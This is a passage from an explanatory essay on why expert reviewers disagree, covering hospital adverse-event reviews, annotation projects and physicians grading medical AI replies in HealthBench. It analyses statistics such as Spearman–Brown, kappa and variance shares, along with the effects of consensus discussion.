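
| Clinicians who would give the same verdict | Three reviewers split 2–1 | Ten reviewers split 6–4 or 5–5 |
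|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 66% |
| 80% | 48% | 12% |
| 95% | 14% | 0.1% |

Suppose that half of an organiser's cases divide clinicians evenly and the other half divide them 80 to 20. If three reviewers split two to one on a case, the chance that it is evenly divided rises from 50% to only 61%. If ten reviewers split 6–4 or closer, it rises to 85%. An organiser who can't get ten reviewers for every case could start with three and send only the split cases to seven more. The organiser should then analyse the seven new votes separately, because the cases were chosen for having split and the first three votes will exaggerate how divisive they are.

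The formula that gave the reliability of several reviews of a death is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. Rearranged, it gives the number of reviewers needed:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

where r is the reliability of one review and R is the reliability wanted. For a target of 0.8, this gives the 12 reviewers already mentioned if r is 0.25, but 25 at the Canadian hospital's reliability of 0.14, and only 4 if a single review has a reliability of 0.5. Raising the target to 0.9 with r at 0.25 takes 27.

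A reliability of 0.8 means that another panel of the same size would rank the cases in much the same way, not that the reviewers agree. Adding reviewers measures a split more precisely but doesn't remove it. If clinicians divide evenly over the man who will not leave his disabled wife, 12 of them will split about six to six, and 100 will split about 50 to 50. Weber-Genzel and colleagues cite a project that collected 100 labels for each of 3,000 language items, and most of the items stayed divided.

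Many projects add one reviewer to break ties. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), two annotators judged 100 apparent disputes over whether an earlier paper had already published a finding, and agreed on 81 about whether the dispute was genuine. A third annotator, who could not see their answers and so voted independently, judged the 63 disputes on which they had differed over any question, and the majority decided. But a third vote on a yes-or-no question always produces a majority, however close the case. The researchers were more cautious about the type of dispute, on which the first two annotators had agreed only 52 times, and dropped those labels.

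Organisers can also remove one cause of disagreement, unclear guidelines, before they add reviewers. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), annotators worked through about 50 pilot samples, and the researchers revised the guidelines wherever they proved unclear. Five people then labelled each sample independently. All five chose different labels on only about 1% of samples, so the paper concludes that the remaining disagreements come from particular boundary cases and not from unclear guidelines. The pilot is sensible, but the test is weak because five people guessing at random among five labels would all differ only 3.8% of the time. Comparing how often one person dissented with how often the vote divided evenly would have been more informative.

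### Planting cases with known answers

Mistakes on clear cases with known answers are a fairly direct measure of lapses of attention. The organiser mixes these cases, unmarked, with the ordinary ones. Because a reviewer whose attention fails is still right by luck half the time, an error rate of 5% on the planted cases implies lapses on about 10% of cases.

Results on planted cases can also show how much disagreement is not due to lapses. Suppose three clinicians each get 2% of the planted cases wrong. Lapses at that rate would split them on about 6% of clear cases (3 × 0.02 × 0.98). If they split on 25% of the ordinary cases, most of those splits must have another cause, such as close cases or a gap in the standard.

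Most projects include too few cases with known answers to tell close cases from poor reviewing. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), 14 annotators who had passed a qualifying round labelled the sentiment of comments on Bangladesh's July Uprising. Checks with known answers made up 2% of the comments they saw, so an annotator who labels 500 comments would see ten checks. If she gets 5% of clear cases wrong, she has a 60% chance of passing all ten. She would have to get about 59 checks right in a row before the organiser could be 95% confident that her error rate was below 5%.

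The planted answers also have to be beyond dispute. If some are borderline, the checks measure how well reviewers guess the organiser's preferences. The Bangladeshi project paused any annotator who fell below the required agreement and retrained them on "the relevant ambiguity cases". Some of these annotators may have been careless, but others may have read an ambiguous comment in a defensible way and then learned to read it as the project did.

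Reviews of AI advice need planted cases on both sides of the threshold, since a clinician who approves everything will score perfectly if all the planted advice is sound. The planted cases should also be as long and untidy as real ones, since lapses are probably more common in long records.

### Changing only the outcome

None of the methods so far would expose a bias that reviewers share on ordinary cases. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested for one by changing the outcomes of cases. They took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the harm was temporary or permanent. They divided the versions at random into two sets, and 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate,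 or impossible to judge.

Caplan and colleagues prepared two versions of 21 anaesthesia cases, one with temporary harm and one with permanent harm. The care and everything the anaesthetist could have known were the same in both versions, but in 15 of the 21 pairs reviewers judged the care more harshly when the injury was worse. Changing the harm from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. The cases came from eight classes of anaesthetic complication, so the effect was not limited to one kind of accident.

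A shared bias can even make reviewing look better. Suppose half of all reviewers would approve of the care in the mild version of a case, so two of them agree 50% of the time. If a permanent injury cuts approval by 31 points, to 19%, two reviewers will agree 69% of the time (0.19² + 0.81²). Agreement rises only because the injury shifts reviewers' judgments in the same direction.

Outcome bias varies with the question reviewers are asked. In a survey of physicians based on malpractice cases, changing the patient's outcome barely affected how many said the patient should have been referred to a specialist, while changing how the patient had presented affected it substantially. Physicians may think more about the symptoms when asked what should have been done next than when asked to grade a colleague's care.

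Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough. Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to judge decisions about medical treatment and gambles, and made clear to them that they had all the information the decision-maker had. People rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well, although those asked whether outcomes should count said no. PSNet, an American patient safety website, advises hiding the outcome from reviewers when they classify diagnostic mistakes. For the man with chest pain, that means removing any later message he sent from a hospital bed.

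An organiser can use the same method to test attention by changing a fact that should matter. Half of the clinicians might read the original exchange, and half a version in which the man's pain spreads to his left arm. If the two halves give nearly the same average risk estimate, the clinicians are overlooking the new symptom or giving it little weight. Like Caplan's design, this shows a tendency of the group but not which verdicts are mistaken.

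### Asking how sure reviewers are

Reviewers often know when a case is close, but they cannot report it on a form with only two boxes. The simplest remedy is a third box marked "too close to call". However, this replaces one threshold with two, and reviewers will disagree about those as well.

For the man whose risk is 1.9 in 100, two clinicians whose estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4 give opposite verdicts 48% of the time without the third box. If they tick "too close to call" whenever their estimate falls within 0.3 of the threshold of 2, each clinician ticks it only 53% of the time, accepts the advice 31% of the time and rejects it 16% of the time. Opposite verdicts fall to 10%. But in another 50% of pairs, one clinician ticks "too close to call" and the other gives a verdict, so total disagreement rises from 48% to 60%. The form would look worse to an organiser who checked only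 raw agreement, but the option is still worth having because most of the disagreements are now smaller and more of them show that the case is close.

Reviewers may not use an option for unclear cases as intended. In the Setswana project, annotators could label a tweet "mixed" or "indeterminate", but these labels and complete three-way splits together made up less than 3% of the tweets. Pairs of annotators disagreed 1,448 times over "negative" and "neutral". "Indeterminate" mainly covered tweets that nobody could understand or classify with confidence, so an annotator who leaned slightly towards "negative" may not have considered the tweet indeterminate.

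Recording a confidence score alongside the verdict avoids forcing the choice. The Bangladeshi project recorded a score with each of the two original labels, as well as the senior reviewer's decision in disputes. When two hesitant clinicians give opposite verdicts, the case is probably borderline. Disagreement between two confident clinicians is harder to interpret. They may firmly disagree about a question that the standard leaves open, or one of them may have missed a sentence, which wouldn't make that clinician feel any less sure.

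When clinicians disagree confidently, it can help to ask each of them to predict how colleagues will vote. A clinician who sees that a case is borderline should predict an even split. One who knows that she is stricter than most will reject the advice and predict that she will be outvoted. One who has missed the remark about pressing on the ache will reject the advice and expect the others to do the same, so the result will surprise her. But people commonly assume that others share their views, so a strict clinician who doesn't know she is strict will be surprised as well. A dissenter's surprise is therefore a reason to reread the case without presuming who is right.

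### Showing reviewers each other's reasons

A reviewer's confidence and predictions do not show what the reviewer was thinking. In VariErr NLI, annotators judged each other's reasons without knowing who had written them, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues did not ask them to agree on an answer. An annotator could accept the reasons for two opposite labels, as we would expect in an underdetermined case.

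The annotators endorsed 89% of their own 1,933 reasons, and at least two of the three colleagues endorsed 83%. Agreement rose to 0.69 after removing the labels that colleagues rejected, compared with 0.50 after removing the labels that annotators had withdrawn themselves. Some of that rise is automatic because discarding unpopular labels leaves popular ones. But an average of 1.28 different labels per item remained, so some items kept more than one label that most colleagues accepted.

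Annotators and their colleagues did not always reject the same reasons. One item asked whether newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5, given that low marginal costs might bring the price down to 5 or 6 cents. An annotator marked this as a contradiction because the text gives a price of 5 or 6 cents, not $5. She later rejected her own reason, probably because a low price for some preprints doesn't rule out a high price for others, but two of her three colleagues accepted it. Her label therefore counts as a mistake if she is the judge, but as valid if the majority of her colleagues decides.

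Judging reasons also brings back the problem that some judges are stricter than others. When Chew and colleagues analysed these judgments, the judge's strictness accounted for much more variation than who had written the reason (variances of 1.16 and 0.02). Under their model, a typical judge accepts a typical reason about 90% of the time, compared with about 76% for a judge one standard deviation stricter and about 97% for a judge one standard deviation more lenient. These figures are rough because there were only four judges, but organisers should not treat one colleague's rejection as proof of a lapse.

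People also find it easier to accept an existing answer than to produce it themselves. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators reconstructed the unstated parts of arguments in tweets, and validators later chose the best of these reconstructions or wrote their own. The validators agreed with the original annotators more often than the annotators had agreed with each other, which the paper attributes to the validators' easier task. A high acceptance rate in a validation round is therefore weak evidence that the original labels were reliable.

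An organiser can measure this pull by collecting an independent verdict first. *RITE* (2026), a test of how AI shopping agents cope when their tools silently return wrong results, used an automatic grader and had people check 100 of its verdicts. Three annotators first labelled each case blind. The interface then showed them the automatic label and its rationale, and they could agree, disagree or answer "unsure". Agreement with the blind labels measures how well the grader matches independent judgment. If agreement is much higher once the annotators have seen the rationale, they either noticed something they had missed or were persuaded of something doubtful. Asking them what changed their minds would help show which happened.

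Annotators can also classify their own disagreements. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three experts re-examine 47 English Reddit comments that implied something hostile, with access to each other's answers. The experts corrected their errors and classified the remaining differences. All three had originally given the same answer on 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After errors were corrected and differing answers that were both right were counted as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of the comments for every question. Errors explained the disagreement on 2% to 21% of comments, and most of the remaining disagreements were differences in interpretation that the experts accepted as valid.

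The low initial agreement was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the labels. But the sample was small and included only comments on which the three had already agreed about the basic questions. They also classified their own disagreements, and may have preferred "both of us were right" to "I made a mistake". An outsider who knows the standard could check a sample of the classifications.

In decision reviews, this step would be most useful if it asked two separate questions. After giving her own verdict and reason, each clinician reads her colleagues' anonymized reasons and answers whether each is a defensible application of the standard, and whether she still stands by her own verdict. If she withdraws it because she missed a fact, the original verdict was a lapse. If she stands by it and also accepts the opposing reason, the standard probably allows both verdicts. If both sides keep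 their verdicts and reject each other's reasons, they may be applying different standards, and repeating the exercise with new clinicians would show how common each view is.

### Which check to run next

Few organisers can afford all these methods, so the pattern they already see has to decide which one to try.

| Pattern observed | Likeliest cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers repeat their own verdicts but contradict each other | Different reviewer standards, or a gap in the written one | Ask for risk estimates as well as verdicts, then compare reasons |
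| Reviewers contradict themselves, but only on close cases | Borderline cases | Use a graded scale and add reviewers |
| One reviewer gets clear planted cases wrong | Lapses | Show her what she missed and reread a sample of her other verdicts |
| Disagreement grows during the project on a random mix of cases | Fatigue or a drifting standard | Repeat some early cases |
| Verdicts move when only the outcome changes | A shared bias | Hide the outcome and review again |
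| Confident, opposite verdicts survive an exchange of reasons | An underdetermined case | Ask whether the written standard covers it |

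## Does discussion settle the disagreement or hide it?

Many organisers go beyond exchanging written reasons and ask the reviewers to talk until they can report one verdict, hoping that somebody will point out an overlooked fact or reconsider a hasty opinion. The reviewers usually end up agreeing, but this may be because they found the right answer or because they stopped arguing.

### What talking can change

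Discussion is best at correcting lapses. A clinician who missed the remark about pressing on the ache will probably withdraw her verdict as soon as a colleague points it out. Suppose two clinicians each independently overlook a decisive sentence in one case in ten. If they compare notes, they will miss it only when both have overlooked it, which happens in one case in a hundred.

Discussion can also lead reviewers to read a rule the same way. If two clinicians notice that they read "acceptable" differently for the man who won't leave his disabled wife, they can choose one reading, and their verdicts will match. But another pair may choose the other reading unless the first pair writes its choice down and the organiser adds it to the standard.

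Discussion cannot move a close case away from the threshold. For the borderline man at 1.9 in 100, two clinicians whose estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4, as before, agree 52% of the time when they work alone. If each verdict instead comes from a pair who pool their estimates perfectly, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 / √2, or 0.28, and two such pairs agree 54% of the time. Pooling helps more for a man at 1.6, where agreement rises from 73% to 86%, but the organiser could get that gain by averaging the two estimates without a meeting.

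Agreement after discussion is poor evidence that a disagreement was settled, since a procedure designed to end in consensus will usually produce it. For *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, a nurse independently checked 35 hospital records and agreed with the first review on 30 (kappa 0.59). The paper reports 100% agreement after further review and consensus. Agreement would have reached 100% whether the reviewers had corrected five mistakes or compromised on five hard cases.

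A better test is to give the same cases to two separate groups, let each reach its own consensus, and compare the results. If discussion brings out facts that individuals miss, the two groups should agree more often than two individuals do. If each group only works out its own compromise, they should agree no more often than individuals do.

### Two pairs with the same record

Hofer and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2000, in a study that Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, compare with their own work on a Dutch hospital committee. Thirteen physicians made 741 reviews of 95 hospital records. Every patient had suffered a severe adverse event that showed up in laboratory results, such as kidney failure, a dangerous potassium level or poisoning by the heart drug digoxin. (The physicians were probably the same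 thirteen who rated the American deaths, since those reviews came from a project on the same kinds of event.)

Working alone, each physician first rated how far medical care had caused the event and how good the care had been. The physicians then met in pairs, discussed their differences, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated the record again. The researchers compared ratings within each pair and between physicians who had discussed the same record in different pairs.

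| Rating | Physicians compared | Reliability before discussion | Reliability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the event | Same pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Whether care caused the event | Different pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Overall quality of care | Same pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Overall quality of care | Different pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The 0.36 and 0.40 that Klein and colleagues quote as kappas are probably ICCs, because Hofer's team used the ICC for graded ratings and kappa only for a yes-or-no version of them.

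Discussion raised reliability within pairs of physicians from 0.46 to 0.71, but physicians from different pairs agreed hardly more than before. The researchers called the improvement illusory, though a hospital that looked only at the pairs would conclude that discussion works.

A short calculation shows how little the meetings added. Suppose the hospital had used the average of each pair's two ratings. The reliability of that average, compared with another pair's average, is

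b / ((1 + w) / 2)

where b is the reliability between pairs and w the reliability within a pair, treating both as correlations. For the cause of the event, this gives 0.49 before discussion and 0.47 after it. For the quality of care, it gives 0.21 and 0.22. Two physicians who filled in their forms and went home would have produced about as good an answer as two who talked it through. Talking made the partners' ratings more alike, so the second rating added less information to the first.

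Partners also agreed better than strangers before they discussed a record, which suggests that people who work together learn each other's habits. Other hospital reviews show signs of this too. A pooled analysis of 24 studies found higher agreement in studies with five or fewer reviewers. At a Norwegian hospital, three teams reviewed the same 120 records. The two teams that shared members had substantial agreement with each other but only moderate agreement with the third, which was made up of different people.

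Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues (2009) repeated the test on a larger national study in *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve*. Two physicians independently read each of 4,272 patient records from Dutch hospitals. If they disagreed about whether an adverse event had occurred or how preventable it was, they discussed it, according to an earlier version with nearly the same title (Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues, 2008). The two physicians' independent verdicts on whether an adverse event had occurred had a kappa of 0.64. A second pair repeated the whole procedure for 119 records, and the kappa between the two pairs was 0.25.

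Zegers and colleagues concluded that two physicians with a consensus procedure were no more reliable than one physician. The sample was small, at 119 records, and the confidence interval for kappa ran from 0.05 to 0.45. Kappa also shifts with the mix of cases. Even so, the top of that interval is well below the partners' kappa of 0.64.

Klein and colleagues had hoped that discussion by a whole committee would do better than discussion in pairs. Their committee's two rounds of findings on adverse events agreed with a kappa of 0.64 but, as they point out, the same people took part both times. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, a team of two experts re-examined the records of 25 patients a year later and agreed well with its own earlier findings (kappa 0.74), but agreement between different raters was only 0.24. A group, like an individual, can consistently reach findings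 that other reviewers would not.

In a comparison of two independent review teams in Belgium, one team thought it highly probable that medical care had caused 95.5% of the adverse events found, and the other thought so for 38.9%. Measuring agreement within each team would not have revealed this difference in standards. The same caution applies to *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, in which three reviewers worked in pairs on 369 cases. Their kappas rose from between 0.14 and 0.33 to between 0.62 and 0.76 when they rated the cases again. These figures resemble the same-pair rows of Hofer's table, and without a second set of reviewers nobody can tell how much of the rise would occur with other reviewers.

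### Letting groups report that they are stuck

Some disagreements should remain after discussion, and reviewers need a way to report them. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) gave 316 paid online workers that option in one of two tasks. Some judged whether a product review was sarcastic, using reviews on which earlier annotators had split three to two. Others, who were given written definitions, judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

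Each worker first answered alone. The software then formed groups of three with one dissenter, and each group argued by text chat in two rounds. Afterward, each worker privately chose a label again or marked the case "irresolvable". The researchers counted a case as resolved only if everyone in the group ended on the same label. After some workers dropped out, 308 usable groups remained, 102 of which had just two people, on opposite sides.

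Groups were less likely to reach agreement when their members blamed the split on personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. If every member blamed a fuzzy definition, the odds of agreement were about a quarter of those in a group where nobody did. Workers attributed resolutions to somebody spotting an overlooked detail, correcting a false assumption or referring back to the definition. The two sets of reasons roughly match the distinction between lapses and underdetermined cases. However, workers chose their reasons after arguing, when they could already see whether the others would change their minds, and some may have called a case a matter of taste because they had failed to persuade the others.

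Discussion also made workers more accurate on the 25 sentences with known answers. Two small comparison groups reconsidered their answers without talking, and one of them was told who disagreed. Neither group improved, so the arguments probably helped workers more than learning they were outvoted. But the researchers excluded answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", so the later score may have left out some of the hardest cases that the earlier score included.

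In groups that started at two to one, about half ended on the majority's answer. The rest stayed divided or adopted the dissenter's answer. Schaekermann and colleagues take this as a sign that their design discouraged groupthink, the habit of going along with the group. This is weak evidence, because it doesn't show how often the majority had the better answer.

Groups in which one person did most of the writing agreed more often than groups in which everyone wrote about equally. The main writer may have explained what the others had missed, or the others may have given up. On sentences with known answers, the groups with one main writer that reached agreement were also more likely to be right, which favours the first explanation, at least for a question of fact.

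The researchers had up to 16 separate groups discuss each of the ten most ambiguous cases in each task. This design makes it possible to check whether groups that reach a consensus reach the same one. The researchers instead analyzed which groups reached a consensus, but they published the data, so somebody else could make the comparison.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Discussion may be wasted on some cases. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, try to identify these cases from the first round of ratings, before any discussion is arranged. Each annotator marks the range of scores they would accept for an item. The ambiguity score is the average width of these ranges. The disagreement score measures how little the ranges overlap, adjusted for the fact that wide ranges overlap more by chance.

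Suppose two clinicians each mark a range for how acceptable a piece of advice is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If they mark 0.2–0.4 and 0.6–0.8, their ranges are narrow, so the ambiguity score is 0.2. The ranges don't overlap, while chance alone would give an overlap of 0.2, so the disagreement score is also 0.2. If they mark 0.1–0.7 and 0.3–0.9, the ranges are wider and the ambiguity score rises to 0.6. Each range now covers two-thirds of the other, compared with 0.6 expected by chance, so the disagreement score falls to −0.07. The clinicians in the first case are confident and disagree, while those in the second are both unsure.

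When the ranges for an item are wide, Chen and Zhang gather more context. When the ranges are far apart, they have a new group rate the item, discuss it, and propose a general guideline for similar items. This guideline then goes into the instructions, so people who were not in the discussion can use its result.

They tested both remedies on 50 pairs of words, rated for how related they were, and 50 online comments, rated for toxicity. The context was an example sentence for each word, or the comment that the writer was replying to. In the most ambiguous tenth of each set, context reduced the ambiguity score by 21% for the word pairs and 26% for the comments. In the tenth with the most disagreement, the new guidelines reduced the disagreement score by 22% for the word pairs and 11% for the comments. But each tenth is only five items, and items picked for an extreme first measurement tend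 to be less extreme on the second, even without any intervention.

Giving context for every item increased disagreement by 2% for the words and 3.5% for the comments, perhaps because people who understand an item better can also disagree about it more firmly. In a simulation, choosing a remedy for each of the most uncertain items reduced both scores on average, but the reduction was not statistically significant once Chen and Zhang included the items that received no remedy.

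The two scores don't correspond exactly to the causes of a split verdict. A clinician who overlooked a sentence will probably mark a narrow range in the wrong place, so the procedure will send the case to discussion, which is the right remedy for a lapse. The man at 1.9 in 100 is a harder case, because careful clinicians may mark a wide range around the threshold even when they have all the available facts. Looking for more context will then turn up nothing. Chen and Zhang did not intend their procedure to replace ordinary checks for error.

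### Adjudication that records the cause

Another common way to end a disagreement is adjudication, in which a senior reviewer reads the conflicting answers and rules on them. The reviewers need not meet, so nobody yields to a persuasive colleague. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, the adjudicator, a senior haematologist, also classified the disagreements. Each of 500 questions about patients' records went to two of four oncologists, who answered independently. The pairs agreed on 326. The researchers excluded 31 questions, 29 because both oncologists declined to answer and two because the adjudicator did. The adjudicator sorted the other 143 as follows (counts calculated from the paper's percentages).

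| Cause or kind of disagreement | Questions |
|---|---|
| Equivalent answers in different words or formats | 56 |
| An error or omission by one oncologist that would not alter a clinical decision | 52 |
| Different conclusions with different consequences for treatment | 12 |
| Ambiguous question, or insufficient or ambiguous evidence | 10 |
| Only one oncologist answered | 8 |
| Both correct, at different levels of detail | 5 |

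Reporting only that the oncologists initially agreed on 65% of the questions would hide most of this. In 61 of the 143 cases, both answers were right and differed only in wording or detail. Debating these would have wasted the oncologists' time, and a better answer form might have prevented many of them. The 52 harmless errors needed correction rather than debate.

However, the categories mix causes with consequences. The haematologist classed 12 disagreements as significant because they would have changed the patients' treatment, whatever their cause. Some may have been lapses, and others may have come from records that supported two conclusions. An organiser deciding whether to retrain reviewers or rewrite a question would need a separate label for the cause.

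Ten is also almost certainly an undercount of the ambiguous questions. The oncologists had instructions to decline when the record did not clearly support an answer, so some underdetermined questions probably left the set before anyone classified them. Others came to light later, when the AI system's answers differed from the settled ones on 115 questions. The same haematologist found both answers defensible in 39 of these cases and the settled answer wrong in 11. Agreement or adjudication had given each of the 39 a single answer, and nobody recorded another defensible answer until the system gave one.

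Nobody independently checked the haematologist's classification of the oncologists' 143 disagreements, but a second reviewer, one of the original four oncologists, reclassified a sample of 46 of the AI system's 115 divergences, with a kappa of 0.67 over six categories. Reviewers will therefore also differ on how to classify disagreements, though in this sample they differed less than the hospital reviewers did about adverse events.

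### One verdict, with the split on file

There are serious arguments for consensus. A hospital has to decide whether to change a procedure, and an AI developer has to decide whether a reply passes, so somebody must turn three opinions into one. Discussion catches reviewers' lapses, and it is cheaper than finding ten more reviewers. Klein and colleagues add that doctors often dispute a committee's findings instead of improving care, and they expect doctors to accept findings more readily if the committee can reproduce them.

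A stronger argument for a standing committee is that if the same people judge every death in a hospital, they can build up precedent and treat like cases alike. The hospital's doctors may not care that a committee in another city would have decided differently. But this consistency lasts only while the membership stays the same, and it does not make the committee's standard a good one. It also doesn't extend to comparisons between hospitals or trends over years, which is why Zegers and colleagues advised caution about using such reviews to monitor adverse events nationally.

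None of these purposes requires the organiser to discard the original split. The reviewers can record their verdicts and reasons before they talk, then privately record afterwards whether they changed their minds and why. The organiser then issues the majority verdict and keeps these records on file, much as an appeal court issues dissents along with its binding judgment.

For the man who won't leave his disabled wife, the published verdict might be "acceptable". The file would add that the vote was two to one, that one clinician had switched after a colleague pointed out the sentence in which the man refused hospital, and that the dissenter read "acceptable" as "medically best". The organiser could then see that one clinician had missed a sentence and that the standard didn't make clear what "acceptable" meant. If the file contained only the verdict, the organiser would learn neither, and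 the next panel would have to argue the same point again.

This takes longer, and a doctor who wants to contest a finding will use any recorded dissent. Reviewers may also soften their dissents if colleagues can identify them, which is a reason to use pseudonyms, as Schaekermann and colleagues did. And people's accounts of why they changed their minds are not always reliable. If a reviewer says she changed her mind because she had overlooked a fact, an organiser can at least look for that fact in the record. But when a reviewer writes only that her colleagues persuaded her, the organiser cannot tell from that whether she heard a good argument or gave in.

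Anyone who publishes figures based on consensus should describe how the reviewers reached it. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting standard, calls for researchers to state whether reviewers worked alone or together and what consensus technique they used. Readers would learn more if researchers also reported agreement before discussion and, for a sample of cases, agreement between separate groups. That sample has to be fairly large. With 119 records, Zegers and colleagues had a margin of error of about 0.2 either way on their kappa. Halving it would take about four times as many records, each reviewed by two full panels.

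## What lies behind disagreement among experts who grade AI systems?

Experts who grade AI systems often disagree, even though they avoid some of the difficulties that hospital reviewers face. The reply they judge is short, they see everything the system saw, and there is usually no outcome to influence their verdict. HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025, provides a large record of their disagreement. Each case consists of a conversation, one AI reply and one of 34 written criteria, which a physician marks as met or not met.

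Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 cases. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time and split on 22.5% of the cases. Two physicians who each answered "met" at that rate would split on about 35% of cases by chance, so kappa is about 0.36. The rate of disagreement was similar in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation with only two physicians. They gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51.

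### How much of the variation is noise?

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance to the physician and 15.8% to the criterion, and treat the remaining 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because their statistical model has no term for the reply. Even when every physician agrees that one reply is good and another is poor, that difference ends up in the 81.8%.

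The split rate shows roughly how much of the residue is disagreement. When two physicians grade each case, the variance within cases is half the rate at which they split, or 0.225 / 2 = 0.1125. The total variance is 0.1807, which gives the following approximate division:

| Source of variation in verdicts | Share |
|---|---|
| Criterion (some are harder to meet) | 16% |
| Other differences between cases, on which physicians agree | 22% |
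| Physicians' overall severity | 2% |
| Pattern and occasion noise | 60% |

The first two rows add up to the cases' share, about 38%, which is the figure to compare with an ICC. The paper instead compares its 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 among clinicians in another evaluation of medical AI. Going by the 38%, HealthBench's physicians were nearly as reliable as those clinicians.

### What a small physician share rules out

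A share of 2.4% means the physicians' pass rates have a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. If they all graded the same replies, about two-thirds of the physicians would pass between 69% and 82% of them. This rules out large differences in overall severity of the kind Forster and colleagues found among physicians rating adverse events. When Borgohain and Mariathas deleted the votes of seven physicians whose grading stood out, the split rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

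A small physicians' share of the variance does not rule out careless errors. If every physician carelessly reversed 13% of their verdicts, two of them would split on 22.6% of cases, almost exactly the observed rate, yet the physicians' share of the variance would be zero because all of them would be equally careless. The split rate would be about the same if nobody made careless errors and 45% of the cases were coin tosses. The verdicts fit both explanations. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of HealthBench cases, so every split on those cases is one against one, with no majority to show which physician is the dissenter.

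Because nobody graded a case twice, Borgohain and Mariathas had to estimate occasion noise from other data. They suggest that it could make up 20% to 40% of the residue, based on how often the breast pathologists changed their own diagnoses of atypia. But atypia was those pathologists' hardest category, and an estimate for medical chat replies should not rest on the hardest category in another field.

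Physicians with the same average severity can also differ in how strictly they grade particular criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician treats each criterion, it accounted for roughly 8% of the variance. That is about half of the share previously attributed to the criterion, and three times the share attributed to overall severity. Some physicians are apparently stricter than their colleagues on one criterion and more lenient on another, and these differences cancel out in their averages.

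Experts probably also disagree more when a reply only arguably meets a criterion. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical replies. The replies that caused the most trouble were often broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which medicines to avoid. A physician who reads "see a doctor if it gets worse" has to decide whether this counts as saying when to seek emergency care, and two physicians who both read carefully may decide differently.

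### Missing information and uncertain medicine

HealthBench has tags showing what kind of uncertainty a conversation involves. Physicians assigned the tags by consensus in a separate exercise, so the tags do not depend on the verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas had tags for 8,526 cases.

| Kind of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
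| Only the medicine itself is uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

The odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when information was missing or wording was unclear as when there was no uncertainty. Medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that gaps in the information matter more than inherent clinical ambiguity. There is good evidence that the gaps matter, but whether they matter more than clinical ambiguity depends on what the physicians were grading.

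The physicians in these cases were probably grading how the reply handled uncertainty. The split rate over all 8,526 cases is 19.2%, the same as for HealthBench's cluster of criteria on hedging, so these are probably the same cases. Suppose a user asks whether a supplement prevents migraines, the evidence is mixed, and the reply says so. If the criterion is whether the reply admits the uncertainty, every physician can answer "met", whether or not they would recommend the supplement. The result therefore does not show that reviewers would agree when judging a recommendation, such as advice to stay at home, if the medical evidence is uncertain.

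When a conversation lacks context, physicians may disagree because they make different assumptions about the patient, or because they differ on whether the system should have asked for more information before answering. In another set of 3,230 tagged cases, they disagreed on 35.3% of those where the conversation gave too little context and 25.8% of those where it gave enough.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend closing the information gaps in the test conversations, which would help if physicians were making different assumptions. But one of HealthBench's clusters of criteria covers whether a system seeks missing context, which a conversation with nothing missing cannot test. If physicians disagree about when a system should ask, the criterion needs to note the disagreement.

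The effect is larger than the paper's summary suggests. The tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in which cases split, mainly because most conversations with gaps produced no split. Yet if the split rate for conversations with gaps fell to 13.2%, the rate over all the tagged cases would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%, removing nearly a third of the splits.

### Do physicians split on middling replies?

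Borgohain and Mariathas also report that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on those in between. They measured quality by the share of verdicts that were "met". Physicians split on 38.5% of cases in the lowest quality group, where less than half of the verdicts were "met", and on 1.9% of cases in a group where more than 94% were "met".

Much of this is arithmetic. With two graders, every split adds one "not met" verdict, so a group whose verdicts are 94% "met" can have splits on at most 12% of its cases. If half of the verdicts are "met", there is no such limit. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the verdicts on the case they were predicting, the explained variation fell from 8.3% to 3.0%, and they concede that some of the remaining 3.0% may be mechanical too. The lowest group also includes everything from universally bad replies to evenly disputed ones,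 so its split rate cannot show whether physicians agree about the worst replies.

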